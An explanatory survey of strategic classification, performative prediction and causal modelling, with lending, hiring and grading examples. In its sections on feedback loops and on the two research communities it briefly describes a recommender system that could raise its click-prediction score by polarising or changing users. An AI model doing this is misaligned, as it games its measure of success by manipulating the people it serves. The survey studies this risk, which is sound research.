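# Strategic Classification, Feedback Loops and Causal Models in AI Fairness and AI Safety

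## Decisions that change the people they judge

Banks, employers, universities and online platforms use statistical models to predict how people will behave, and act on the predictions. Engineers usually build these models from past records and assume that future cases will resemble past ones. This assumption often fails because of the model itself. People who find out what raises their score change what they do. Decisions based on the predictions, such as refusing a loan or charging a high interest rate, also change people's circumstances, whether or not they know a model exists. Computer scientists study this influence under several names, sometimes as a problem of fairness and sometimes as a problem of AI safety.

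### Once round the lending loop

A bank that makes small loans might tell its customers that using their account regularly will raise their credit limit. Real lenders disclose about this much. FICO, whose credit scores most American lenders use, publishes the weight of each part of the score: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and mix of credit types. It also tells consumers that addressing the factors behind their score can improve it. When a lender publishes nothing, customers can still work out a good deal themselves. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports on nine months of fieldwork among lenders in Nairobi in 2025. A data scientist at a large bank there told the researchers that a limit based on transactions is "subject to manipulation" once customers understand that a busy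 account raises it.

So some customers adapt by passing more payments through the account or leaving more money in it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania which found that qualifying for a bigger loan was among the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts.

Whether these customers have become safer borrowers depends on what they did. Those who saved have a cushion to repay from, but those who moved the same money in and out changed only the bank's records. FICO's categories also cover both kinds of behavior. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) gives the example of a person who opens more credit cards to raise their score without becoming more creditworthy. Someone who pays off old debts to raise their score may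 well become more creditworthy.

The bank then retrains its model on the loans it has made since the last update. A data scientist at a large Nairobi bank said that it updates its models of existing customers every month. The new records describe customers who have already adapted. They also leave out everyone the bank turned down, since a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay or default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) counts this gap as a separate feedback loop. The new model sets new limits, customers learn about them, and the loop starts again. Besides retraining, the bank with the manipulable limit capped how far account activity could raise a limit. It now takes 85% of the final score from credit bureaus and only 15% from its own data.

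Björkegren and colleagues tested how much adaptation harms a model's predictions in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using a phone app they had built to resemble digital credit. The app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if it classified them as, for instance, high earners. When the researchers disclosed the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. The performance of models designed to account for how hard each behaviour was to fake fell by about 8%. Participants stood to gain small cash rewards, not loans, and making more phone calls does not make anyone a high earner. The experiment therefore measures only adaptation that changes people's behaviour without changing the trait being predicted.

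### The bank's model and its causes

The bank's model is a *classifier*, a rule that sorts cases into categories, here "approve" and "refuse". The *features*, written $x$, are the recorded facts that go into the rule: last month's transactions, the savings balance, and the number of late payments. The *label*, written $y$, is what the bank wants to predict, here whether the customer repays. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better decision.

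A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. The simplest loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. A bank that loses more money on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would assign a higher loss to approving someone who defaults than to rejecting someone who would have repaid. Training the classifier means searching for the rule with the lowest average loss on past loans.

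That search only helps if future customers resemble past ones. The *distribution* is how often each combination of features and label occurs, and a *distribution shift* is a change in those frequencies between the loans the bank learned from and the loans it is making now. A recession can cause a shift, and so can the bank's own model. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs.

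The effect on the bank's risk estimates depends on which part of the distribution changes. Suppose more customers now have busy accounts, but a customer with a busy account is as likely to repay as before. Only the mix of features has changed (*covariate shift*), and the old risk estimates still hold. If instead customers with busy accounts become less likely to repay, the link between feature and label has changed (*concept shift*), and the bank is now lending to people it should turn down.

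None of these terms mentions causes. For those, researchers borrow the *structural causal model*: a set of equations, one for each variable, that state how its causes and some random noise produce it. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out. A crude one for the bank might read:

- account activity := a function of income and noise
- repayment := a function of income, debts and noise

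A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In this case, arrows run from income to both activity and repayment, but not from activity to repayment. Activity still predicts repayment quite well because income affects both.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. A customer who shuffles the same money between two accounts intervenes on activity. This replaces the first equation with "activity := 60 transactions". The second equation does not contain activity, so its result does not change. A pay rise intervenes on income and changes both variables.

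A *counterfactual* question asks what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, would a customer who made 12 transactions last month and later defaulted have repaid if she had made 60? To answer, we use what did happen to narrow down the noise in her case, replace the equation for activity with the value 60, and run the equations again. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) point out that adaptation requires this kind of reasoning because people choose their new features based on their old ones.

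The hard part is writing down the right equations. One start-up in the Nairobi study built its first model mainly on six months of cash flow, assuming that customers with large cash flows would surely repay a loan of 500 shillings (about four US dollars). One team member recalled a repayment rate of about 20%. These customers were borrowing from five or six lenders at once, chose which to repay first, and did not mind the small penalties.

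### One correlation, two forecasts

Miller and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, whose code is public and often the work of volunteers. In the company's records, contributions and engineering skill go together. Two graphs would explain that:

- skill → open-source work
- open-source work → skill

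Under the first graph, skill leads engineers to contribute more. Under the second, contributing makes them more skilled. If applicants hear about the screening and start to contribute more, the company gets better engineers only under the second graph.

An invented example shows how completely past data can hide the difference. Open-source work ($X$) and skill ($Y$) are each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The noise terms $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent and normally distributed, also with average 0 and variance 1.

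| | Skill → work | Work → skill |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | $Y := U_1$; $X := 0.6Y + 0.8U_2$ | $X := U_1$; $Y := 0.6X + 0.8U_2$ |
| Best prediction of skill from work | $0.6x$ | $0.6x$ |
| Average squared error before anyone adapts | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gain in skill when an applicant adds 1 unit of work | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average squared error after everyone adds 1 unit | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The two worlds produce identical records, so the company cannot tell which one it is in, however much past data it has on these two variables. The records differ only once people adapt. In the left-hand world, the error then rises to 1.00, which is what the company would get by ignoring the applications and guessing average skill for everybody. In the right-hand world, the old formula works as well as before. Open-source work is a *causal feature* in that world, meaning that changing it would change the outcome.

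Retraining would solve the left-hand company's problem in this toy case, because everyone moved by the same amount and the company can subtract it. Real applicants move by different amounts. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that if the features do not cause the label, people who started with different features can then end up with the same ones, and the lender or employer can no longer tell them apart. More data of the same kind does not recover the lost information. If all the features are causal and are independent of the unrecorded causes, adaptation produces only covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of features changes but their relationship to the label does not.

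### Responding to a rule, and being acted on

The people described so far respond to a rule they know or have guessed, but a system can also act on people directly, whether or not they know it exists. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the lending model of *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so each decision to lend changes the score used for the next one. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender system that picks posts to get the most clicks from a user. Polarising posts might change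 the user's opinions in a way that makes the clicks easier to predict.

A rough test for telling the two kinds of influence apart is whether the effect would persist if nobody knew the rule. Secrecy reduces strategic adaptation, at least for a while. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, note that fear of manipulation is a common reason for keeping classifiers secret, including in credit scoring, but that secrecy is a weak defence because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Secrecy does not prevent the second kind of influence, because a borrower who can't afford an interest rate can't afford it whether or not they know how it was set. To forecast adaptation, a lender needs to know what customers believe about the rule and how much money or effort each change would take, whereas forecasting the effect of a high interest rate requires knowing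 how the rate affects a household budget.

Some feedback loops change the records without necessarily changing the people. Liu and colleagues mention work on predictive policing, in which police watch high-crime neighbourhoods more closely and therefore record more crime there, even if residents behave as before. Other systems are meant to influence people. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a device that warns drivers of a coming collision. If it works, the driver brakes and the prediction turns out false.

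### Two communities and five positions

Fairness researchers belong to the field of AI ethics, which studies bias, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. They fear that the loop will deepen existing disadvantages, even through rules designed to help. Liu and colleagues showed that requiring a bank to lend to two groups at equal rates can lower the disadvantaged group's average credit score, if the bank meets the requirement by lending to people who then default. Safety researchers study whether AI systems, including much more capable future ones, will do what their designers intend, and whether they could cause catastrophic or existential harm. They fear that a system will do well on its measure of success by changing people. Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its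 users easier to predict.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their keywords and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The two groups still overlap, since by the same keywords about half of the authors with two or more papers had work in both fields.

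Work on the loop falls into five positions, and they cut across the two communities to some extent:

1. Hardt and colleagues treat adaptation as *gaming*, meaning adaptation that changes the decision without raising the quality the decision should track, and design classifiers that anticipate it.
2. Miller and colleagues hold that anyone who wants a classifier to encourage *improvement*, adaptation that raises the quality itself, has to solve a problem of causal inference on the way.
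3. Perdomo and colleagues do without a causal graph and describe the response by a single function, from each model a decision-maker could deploy to the data that would follow.
4. Liu and colleagues track what happens to whole groups after a decision, and judge a fairness rule by whether the group it should protect ends up better off.
5. Krueger and colleagues, like Everitt and colleagues, turn from the people to the system and ask whether it stands to gain by changing them.

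## Treating adaptation as gaming to be anticipated

Children who grow up in homes full of books tend to do well at school, so a count of the books at home ought to help a school decide whom to admit. The count would stop helping once the school announced that it was using it, because books are cheap and parents can fill an attic with ones that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues open with this example, which shows their view at its most persuasive because nobody thinks the school should reward parents for buying unread books. The school can still publish its rule and use the information if it works out how far an ambitious parent would go and sets its requirements accordingly.

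### A game in which the lender moves first

Hardt and colleagues describe a game between two players, whom they call Jury and Contestant. Here they will be a lender and an applicant. The lender goes first and publishes a rule $f$, which gives 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". The applicant has features $x$, sees the rule, and may change her features to $x'$. A *cost function* $c(x, x')$ states what each change of features costs the person who makes it, and both players know it. If the loan is worth $v$ to her, her *best response* is the change that gives her the most benefit after subtracting its cost:

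$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \left[\, v f(x') - c(x, x') \,\right]$$

The lender looks for the rule that is right most often after everyone has responded:

$$\max_f \; \Pr\left[\, f(\Delta(x)) = h(x) \,\right]$$

The true label $h(x)$ is 1 for people who will repay. It depends only on $x$, the features the applicant starts with, so changing her features doesn't affect whether she repays. All adaptation in this game is therefore gaming by definition.

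Suppose a lender uses a single score, and applicants who start with a score of 10 or more are qualified, meaning that they will repay. A loan is worth 3 to an applicant, and raising the score by a point costs 1. If the lender sets the bar at 10, everyone who starts between 7 and 10 will raise their score to reach it (assuming that people who would just break even do so). They get loans and default. If the lender raises the bar to 13, an applicant at 10 can still break even by gaining three points, but an applicant at 9.9 would have to spend 3.1 to get a loan worth 3, and gives up. The people who reach 13 are exactly those who started at 10 or above, so the lender makes no mistakes, even though it has published its rule and everyone has gamed it as much as was worthwhile for them.

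Real applicants have many features. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for *separable* costs, where the cost of a change is one number that depends only on the applicant's new features, minus another that depends only on her old ones. The lender then only has to set a single bar, as in the example, but on the first of these numbers. If each feature has a constant cost per unit, the resulting rule weights each feature by that cost. The lender uses its records of who repaid only to decide where to set the bar.

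The method ignores how well each feature predicts repayment because applicants can switch between profiles of the same price at no cost, which erases any distinction the lender draws between them. Given enough past cases, the method's accuracy can come as close as the lender likes to the best that any rule could achieve against applicants who respond to it.

For cost functions in general, however, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a very widely held belief about computation is wrong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, is intractable under a similar assumption.

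Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. Spammers can easily change some features of a message, such as its length, but not those that are their reason for sending it, such as a link to malware. The researchers deliberately gave their method a cost function that was somewhat wrong, and it still beat a standard classifier once spammers gamed even a little. However, they simulated the gaming by calculating how each spammer would respond. The Kenyan field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues is better evidence that it helps to account for how hard features are to fake, because real people did the adapting.

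### Who pays for the higher bar

The lender in the example is now doing very well, but its good customers are not. If nobody could game the score, a customer with a score of 10 would get the loan without spending anything to raise it. With the bar at 13, she has to spend 3 to get a loan worth 3, which leaves her no better off than without the loan. A customer at 12 has to spend 1. This spending only separates good customers from people who would otherwise have passed as them, and it doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

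Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the *social burden* of a rule. It is the least that each qualified person would have to spend to get accepted, averaged over all qualified people:

$$B(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \min_{x' : f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\middle|\; y = 1 \,\right]$$

They proved that the conflict between lender and customers arises whenever adaptation is pure gaming, looking like a better risk always takes more money or effort, and looking like a worse one takes neither. Under those conditions, any rule that is more accurate than the one a lender would use if it ignored gaming also imposes a higher burden on customers. The most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of any rule worth considering, because a stricter one would hurt both sides.

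This leaves the lender with a range of possible bars, from 10 to 13 in the example, and the mathematics does not determine which to use. Milli and colleagues think the right choice will usually lie between the two ends. They mention aid agencies that use machine learning to allocate help after a disaster. The people who most need help are least able to prove it, but false claims use up money meant for them. They also suggest raising the bar gradually, since people take time to learn how to game a new rule.

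The proof does not cover rules that lead people to improve. Milli and colleagues accept that improvement might justify the burden, and a result from 2026 suggests that using causal features can remove the burden.

### When a point costs some people more

So far, a point has cost every applicant the same. Suppose it costs members of a second group 1.5, perhaps because they have less spare money or time. For them, a loan worth 3 justifies raising a score by only two points. The table shows how each bar affects the two groups if qualified people's scores are spread evenly from 10 to 16.

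| Bar | Lowest starting score that gets a loan (point costs 1) | Lowest starting score that gets a loan (point costs 1.5) | Social burden (point costs 1) | Social burden (point costs 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 8 | 9 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 9 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 10 | 11 | 0.75 | 1.13 |

The lender wants the lowest successful starting score to be 10 in both groups, but no single bar achieves that. A bar of 12 is right for the second group, but it lets unqualified members of the first group who started between 9 and 10 get loans. If the bar is 13, it is right for the first group, but qualified members of the second group who started between 10 and 11 are denied loans. A bar between 12 and 13 leads to some of both errors.

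Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that this pattern holds whenever one group has higher costs and the lender has to use one rule for everybody, as it usually must when the groups differ by race or another protected characteristic. The only errors any sensible rule makes are accepting unqualified people from the low-cost group and refusing qualified people from the high-cost group. Knowing each group's exact costs does not help the lender avoid this pattern.

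The last two columns of the table show the gap in burden widening as the bar goes up. Milli and colleagues proved that the gap widens when one group faces higher costs. It also widens when costs are the same but the qualified members of one group tend to start with lower scores. They found the second pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, in which black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A lender that raises its bar to keep out applicants who game their scores therefore puts more of the burden on creditworthy black applicants. The scores are real, but the researchers had to assume the cost of raising a score by one point, so the study supports the direction of the effect but not a particular size.

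An obvious remedy is to help the second group pay. Suppose the lender starts with a bar of 12 because it thinks turning away a good borrower is the worse mistake. If it then covers a third of the second group's costs, a point costs both groups 1, and the lender can raise the bar to 13 and make no mistakes about either group.

The subsidy makes none of the people who receive it better off. Someone at 10 used to buy two points at 1.5 each and now buys three at 1 each, so she pays 3 either way. Someone at 11 used to pay 1.5 and now pays 2. Someone at 12 used to pay nothing and now pays 1. The first group also loses, since its members between 9 and 10 no longer get loans and those between 10 and 13 pay more than before. Only the lender can gain, and only if the extra accuracy is worth more to it than the subsidy costs.

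Hu and colleagues proved that such cases exist and worked through three of them. In one, scores run from 0 to 1, and the lender covers about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises its acceptance threshold from roughly 0.40 to 0.55. The lender classified that group perfectly before the subsidy, but afterwards it refuses qualified members with scores between 0.30 and 0.35. In another, the lender counts refusing a qualified person as twice as bad as accepting an unqualified one, and its subsidy still leaves nobody in either group better off. In some cases, both groups and the lender would even prefer that nobody could change their features.

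Subsidies can do harm, but this example isn't a general case against them, because the harm comes from the lender raising its standard. If the invented lender had started at 13 and stayed there, the same subsidy would have let in the second group's members between 10 and 11 and saved the others money. Hu and colleagues point out that a conscientious lender can avoid the harm by keeping its standard where it was.

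The effect of a subsidy also depends on what it pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) analyses a subsidy that lowers the cost of *recourse*, the steps an applicant can take to earn a better decision, but not the cost of manipulation. Large enough subsidies of this kind narrow the gap between groups. In the model of Hu and colleagues, by contrast, the lender subsidises gaming of its own rule, so it is unsurprising that it then defends itself against that gaming.

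### Do people respond this precisely?

The calculations above assume that applicants know the rule, know their costs, and move exactly as far as is worth the cost. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue that this is a poor description of people and a risky basis for setting a rule. Hardt also helped develop the original game.

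Their first objection is that perfect best response predicts a pattern that real data mostly lack. With the bar at 13, everyone between 10 and 13 moves to exactly 13, so the lender should see a cluster of scores at 13 and none just below it. American lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, yet credit scores from 2003 show neither a cluster at 620 nor a gap below it. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to buy a few fake reviews, but the distribution of ratings does not jump at the rounding points either.

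Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the cutoffs, because teachers raised marks that fell just short. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed its grading in 2012. The teachers knew the cutoff and controlled the mark, which is about as close as real cases come to the textbook assumption. Students had as much reason to care about the cutoff, but their own behavior produced no such jump. The credit scores are weaker evidence, since lenders use different cutoffs and consider other information, which would blur any cluster of scores at a cutoff.

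Letting costs vary from person to person does not fix the model. Costs determine who changes their behaviour, but the model still predicts that everyone who does will change just enough to reach the threshold. In the Kenyan experiment, participants who could see the decision rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely differing amounts.

The second objection concerns retraining. If everyone games perfectly, a bar of 13 is *performatively stable*, meaning that it best fits the data that its own deployment produces. Now suppose a few applicants ignore the rule and the lender learns every applicant's outcome, including the outcomes of those it refused. With any bar above 10, the lender's records include some good risks below the bar. Lowering the bar to 10 would admit them without admitting anyone worse, because the gamers are already at the bar. But with the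 bar at 10, the records include many people at exactly 10 who default, and a slightly higher bar would exclude them, so no bar is stable. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that this happens however small the share of people who ignore the rule, and that repeated retraining makes the lender swing between leniency and strictness.

Their third objection is moral. They argue that a decision-maker with several plausible models should not pick the one that is hardest on the public. Under mild further conditions, assuming perfect best response leads to the highest bar, and so the highest social burden, of all models in which nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth and nobody loses a loan because the bar went down.

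In their alternative, *noisy response*, each person best-responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. An applicant aims at $\theta + \xi$ instead of the true bar $\theta$, where $\xi$ is a random error with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. With the bar at 13, an applicant who aims for 12.4 falls short and wastes her money, while one who aims for 13.8 spends more than she needs to. The pile and the gap both smooth out. At least one locally stable rule always exists, even if some people never adapt. For a single score with a constant cost per point, Jagadeesan and colleagues also proved that the most accurate bar imposes a strictly lower burden under noisy response than under perfect best response.

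The case for noisy response rests on proofs and simulations. The model does not explain where the errors come from. A lender would also have to estimate $\sigma$, for instance by asking customers what they think the rule is. Still, the model fits the scattered responses in Kenya better than the original assumption does.

Assuming perfect best response as a precaution can lead a lender to make more mistakes, even though it ensures that the lender never faces more gaming than it expected. If starting scores are evenly spread and more than half of the first group ignores the rule, a bar of 10 leads to fewer mistakes about that group than a bar of 13, which excludes all the qualified people between 10 and 13 who did not adapt.

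### The approach in 2025 and 2026

Despite this criticism, the vast majority of the literature still models people as best-responding, usually to a rule they fully know, according to Podimata's 2025 survey. The exceptions she lists include methods that need only a limit on how far anyone can change their features, and models of people who misjudge how much weight the rule gives each feature.

Some of the work she reviews also weakens the early guarantees. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) showed that a lender that plans around one assumed cost function may have no useful guarantee unless that function is exactly right. They propose planning for the worst case over a range of possible costs. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that hiding the rule can improve a lender's predictions but can also worsen them, because applicants are easier to anticipate when they know the rule.

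*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes audit risk as a way to deter gaming without raising the bar. In the lending example, an expected audit penalty of 3 for a faked score would make faking pointless. The bar could then go back to 10, and qualified people would clear it without doing anything extra. Audits work if applicants are misreporting something an auditor can check. They don't help with the parents who filled their attic, because those parents really do own the books.

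## Separating gaming from improvement with a causal model

Parents could also read the books to their children, who might then do better at school. The game that Hardt and colleagues describe excludes this possibility because it assumes that a person's true label depends only on the features they start with. Without that assumption, a published rule can lead people to become better students, borrowers or engineers, provided that its designer knows which changes help.

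That is easy to get wrong. Miller and colleagues mention employers who reward staff for punctuality, and cite evidence suggesting that this doesn't raise productivity, even though it sounds plausible that it would.

### Designers who already know the causes

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) describe a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. A student has a fixed number of hours and can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. In one version, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. Studying is therefore a slower way to raise either mark than cheating on the test or copying the homework.

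The teacher can still get the student to study. Suppose each hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test score and the homework score, while each hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone and each hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score alone. If the test and the homework each count for half the grade, an hour of studying raises the grade by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by only 1.5, so the student studies. The same is true for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating raises the grade by 2.4 points, more than the 2 points from studying, so the student cheats.

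Sometimes no weights work. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, a student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying. Both marks would stay the same, and she would have 12 minutes left over to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some weighted sum of the marks will get the student to spend all her time studying unless she can make a substitution like this, in which case no grading scheme that rewards higher marks will.

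For this to work, the teacher must know how effort turns into marks, which Kleinberg and Raghavan explicitly assume. The teacher also decides in advance to encourage studying, which presupposes that studying makes students learn.

*Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020) studies a population whose members start from different places. It looks for the scoring rule with the largest *gain*, the rise in average quality once everyone has responded. Quality depends on many features, and the designer sees only some of them. If quality is a weighted sum of features and people benefit from every extra point of score, the best rule keeps the true weights on the visible features and drops the hidden ones. The designer can find this rule without data about the population.

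A pass mark makes the problem harder, because only people close to it will bother to move. In one example, quality depends equally on three features, and the designer can't see the first. Everyone starts at zero on the first two and differs only on the third. If the rule uses the true weights on the second and third features, it motivates only the people near the pass mark. A rule that uses only the second feature, with a pass mark everybody can just reach, motivates the entire population. If the third feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and nobody will move more than 1 unit, using the second feature alone produces at least 20 times the gain in quality.

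Haghtalab and colleagues also found an efficient method that achieves at least close to a quarter of the best possible gain, provided that people's features contain some random noise and there is a good tool for finding where people cluster. But they concede that they "assumed we know the true mapping of features to qualities". Miller and colleagues call such a function the strongest possible causal model. In this model, the features cause the quality by exactly specified amounts, with no noise.

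### Adaptation as an intervention

Miller and colleagues separate two questions that these designs combine, namely what people will change and what the change will do. For the first question, they keep the best response from strategic classification and write $\Delta(x,f)$ for the features that a person starting with $x$ has after responding to the classifier $f$.

For the second question they use a structural causal model that contains the features, the label and the classifier's output. Adapting is an intervention on the features that the person changes. Her label afterwards is

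$$Y_{X:=\Delta(x,f)}(\{X=x\})$$

The subscript is the intervention, and the part in brackets gives her original features. The whole expression is the value $Y$ would have if her features became $\Delta(x,f)$, given that they were originally $x$.

It matters that the original features stay in the formula. One of the paper's examples has three variables, which we can think of as an applicant's practice ($X$), engineering skill ($Y$) and score on a coding test ($Z$):

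- $X := U_X$
- $Y := X + U_Y$
- $Z := Y + U_Z$

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with average 0 and variance 1. $U_Y$ might be talent, and $U_Z$ luck on the day.

Suppose an applicant has practice 0 and a score of 2, which is 2 points higher than her practice would predict. Talent and luck vary equally, so our best guess is that each contributed one point, and her expected skill is 1. Now suppose she hears about the test and raises her practice to 0.75 and her score to 3.25.

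The right forecast of her skill is 1.75, which is her estimated talent of 1 plus 0.75 from the new practice. An employer who looks up past applicants with her new numbers will expect a skill of 2, which is too high because it treats her coached score as further evidence of talent. An employer who asks what 0.75 units of practice would do for a random person will expect only 0.75, which leaves out the evidence from her history that she is talented.

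The *improvement* that a classifier causes is the average change in the label over everybody. If $Y_{\text{before}}$ is a person's label without any adaptation, and $Y_{\text{after}}$ is the counterfactual label defined above, then

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}}\,\right]$$

$I(f)$ is what a medical trial would estimate if exposure to the classifier were the treatment and the label were the patient's health. It is close to the gain that Haghtalab and colleagues maximise, but it doesn't require a known formula for quality. Miller and colleagues say that a classifier incentivizes improvement if $I(f)$ is above zero, and gaming otherwise. A classifier that nobody reacts to therefore counts as incentivizing gaming, which is odd but doesn't affect the proofs. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that the terms "improvement" and "gaming" usually reflect the decision-maker's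 point of view, and that some scholars defend gaming as a legitimate way for people to exercise control.

### A test score that causes nothing

Only a change in a causal feature can change the label. But Miller and colleagues use the three-variable example to show that we can't reliably predict gaming just by checking whether a classifier uses non-causal features.

Let the employer judge applicants by the test score alone, so that $f = z$. The score has no effect on skill. An applicant who changes her practice by $a_X$ and her score by $a_Z$ pays

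$$c(a) = \tfrac12\, a^\top C a, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The negative entries mean that raising both together costs less than the two changes would cost separately. She chooses $a$ to maximise $a_Z - c(a)$, and setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

$$1.25\,a_X - 0.75\,a_Z = 0, \qquad -0.75\,a_X + 1.25\,a_Z = 1$$

The solution is $a_X = 0.75$ and $a_Z = 1.25$. Skill goes up one for one with practice, so $I(f) = 0.75$. She practises only to raise her score. With practice, she gains 1.25 at a cost of 0.625, so she is 0.625 better off. If she worked only on the score, her best option would be to raise it by 0.8, leaving her 0.4 better off.

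The result changes completely with the costs, even though the classifier and the causal graph stay the same:

| Effect of practice on the cost of a higher score | Off-diagonal entry of $C$ | Change in practice | Change in score | $I(f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | −0.75 | +0.75 | +1.25 | 0.75 |
| None ($C$ is the identity matrix) | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Raises it | +0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 |

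The last row might describe applicants who give up real practice to make time for test tricks. They score higher and become worse engineers.

In the middle row, though, the applicant overlooks the indirect effects of her changes. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) stress in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* that changing one feature also changes the features downstream of it. For example, opening another credit card lowers the percentage of available credit that a person is using. In the table, practice makes the applicant more skilled, and skill raises her score without further effort, but the best-response formula counts only the changes she makes to the score directly.

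If she did take it into account, a unit of practice would add as much to her score as a unit of test preparation. With the identity matrix, she would then choose one unit of each, and her skill would rise by 1 instead of 0. Real applicants presumably know that practice helps with tests. The general lesson still holds, if anything more strongly, but the exact figures depend on applicants not knowing this.

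### From good incentives to a causal graph

The main theorem concerns what Miller and colleagues call the *good incentives problem*. Given the joint distribution of features and label, and a cost function, the task is to return a classifier with $I(f) > 0$, or "Fail" if none exists. This requirement is weaker than that of Haghtalab and colleagues, since any improvement is enough.

Suppose somebody had an *oracle*, a procedure that always solves this problem correctly. Suppose also that they knew the *skeleton* of a causal graph, which shows the variables that have a direct causal link but not the direction of the arrows. The theorem states that they could find the direction of every arrow by using the oracle once per link. The proof goes like this:

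1. Pick a link between two variables, $X_i$ and $X_j$. Treat $X_j$ as the label and all the other variables as features. Add one more feature, $\tilde X_i$, which is a copy of $X_i$.
2. Choose a cost function that lets people change $X_i$ for free and charges them $2B$ for changing anything else, where $B$ is the largest size that any variable can have. No decision is worth that much, so people will change only $X_i$.
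3. Ask the oracle for a classifier that raises $X_j$ on average.
4. If the arrow runs from $X_j$ to $X_i$, then $X_i$ can't affect $X_j$ even by a roundabout route, because the route and the arrow would form a loop, and causal graphs of this type have no loops. People can't change anything that matters to the label. No classifier works, and the oracle has to return "Fail".
5. If the arrow runs from $X_i$ to $X_j$, assume that some way of resetting $X_i$ raises $X_j$ on average. Write $h$ for the value that a given person should move to. A classifier that gives 1 to people whose $X_i$ equals $h$, and 0 to everyone else, will get them all to move there, since moving is free. A working classifier exists, so the oracle can't return "Fail".

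"Fail" therefore means that the arrow points at $X_i$, and any other answer means that it points away from $X_i$.

The copy is needed because the right target $h$ may depend on a person's original value of $X_i$. If a classifier computed the target from the current value instead, the target would change whenever she changed $X_i$. The copy preserves her original value only if it doesn't change with $X_i$, so it has to be something like a record that the employer made before announcing the rule.

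The proof doesn't need people to respond perfectly, only to avoid bad choices, because everyone who moves to $h$ gets a benefit of 1 and everyone who does anything else gets nothing or loses out. The objections that Jagadeesan and colleagues raise to perfect best response therefore don't apply here.

The software company that screens applicants by their open-source work could have the same records whether contributing causes skill or skill causes contributing. Suppose applicants can change only their contributions, at no cost. Rewarding contributions can then raise skill in the first case, but no rule can raise it in the second. The oracle therefore has to return a classifier in the first case and "Fail" in the second, even though the records and costs it is given are identical. No procedure can do that without an experiment or some prior knowledge of how people become skilled.

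### When a cause can't raise the average

Step 5 assumes that whenever one variable causes another, people can raise the second on average by changing the first, if they can choose the new value based on their other features. Miller and colleagues proved that this holds for a broad class of models in which each variable is some function of its causes plus independent noise. They also assume that causally linked variables don't look independent in the data by coincidence.

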